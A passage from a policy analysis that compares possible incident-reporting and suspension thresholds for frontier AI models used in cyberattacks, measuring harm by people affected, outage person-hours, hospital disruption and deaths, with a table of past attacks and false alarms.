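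A trigger of 100,000 people losing service would cover the 2015 and 2016 blackouts in Ukraine and perhaps the loss of heating in Lviv. A trigger of a ten-minute interruption would cover far more, including most ransomware attacks that shut down a hospital's systems and the three-hour failure of a pumping station in Georgia, if these count as critical infrastructure. It would also cover many short interruptions that hurt nobody. Neither trigger would cover a change to a chemical dose that left the water running, which is one of the more dangerous things an attacker could do at a waterworks.

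The Chinese rules treat the number of people affected and the length of the outage as separate conditions, but multiplying them would give a better measure of danger. One possibility, which is not a published proposal, is a trigger of one million person-hours without power or heating, such as 100,000 people for ten hours. At the death rates of the Spanish, New York and Texas blackouts, an outage of that size would cause between 0.4 and 1.5 deaths. The trigger would cover the 2015 Ukrainian attack, estimated at up to 3.4 million person-hours, and the disruption in Lviv, at about 4.8 million. It would exclude the 2016 Kyiv blackout, at no more than about 240,000 person-hours.

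The trigger would still produce false alarms. At the New York rate, an outage of exactly one million person-hours would cause 0.47 deaths on average. If deaths occur independently, such an outage has about a 63% chance of killing nobody.

Hospitals need a different measure. By the Minnesota team's estimates, there is one extra death for every 70 to 80 Medicare patients in hospital when an attack begins, which is about as many as two average hospitals have at any time. A trigger set at two hospitals losing access to patient records would cover the attacks on hospitals in San Diego and Ireland and on the large American chains. It would not cover the attacks on single hospitals in Düsseldorf and Alabama, and it would not clearly apply to the Synnovis attack, because doctors in London could still read their patients' records.

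Counting patients whose care was diverted or postponed would work better for an attack like the one on Synnovis. In the first week after that attack, the two main hospital groups postponed more than 800 operations and 700 outpatient appointments. A trigger of 1,000 patients, again not a published proposal, would have been reached more than a year before the public learned of the death. It would also have covered WannaCry, which led to thousands of cancelled appointments but no measurable rise in emergency department deaths.

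This count can miss harm, because a hospital that keeps operating without its computers may divert nobody. Part of Kidd's complaint about the Alabama hospital was that it admitted her without telling her about the attack. Hospitals might also avoid diverting patients if diversion brought unwelcome attention, even when it was safer. A reporting rule would therefore need to cover suspected deaths and injuries as well.

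The table compares the designs, on the assumption that a frontier model carried out each attack.

| Trigger | Past attacks it would probably capture | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 casualties | none from confirmed victims; perhaps Ascension from an estimate | very few |
| Thousands of deaths | none | almost none |
| 50 deaths, with a chance above one in 5,000 a year | the Saudi plant, if such attacks were likely | nearly every alarm, judged by what happened next |
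| One suspected death | London, Alabama, Düsseldorf | Düsseldorf |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | most of the major attacks | thefts of data that endanger nobody |
| 100,000 people without a service | Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, perhaps Lviv | large but brief outages |
| One million person-hours | Ukraine in 2015, Lviv | somewhat over half of the outages near the limit |
| Ten minutes without a critical system | most hospital shutdowns, Ukraine, Georgia | many brief interruptions |
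| 1,000 patients diverted or postponed | London, WannaCry | possibly WannaCry |

False alarms would do much less harm under a reporting rule than under a rule for suspending models, because an unnecessary suspension could interrupt the work of millions of people, while an unnecessary report takes up only some of a developer's and an agency's time. A state could therefore keep the threshold of 50 for emergency powers and require reports after a suspected death, a million person-hours without power or disrupted care for 1,000 patients.

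The number of reports would probably be manageable, because storms and ordinary faults would not count unless a frontier model was involved. Missed reports would be harder to prevent, because a utility can count the customers who lost service but usually can't tell whether the attacker used a model, or which one.
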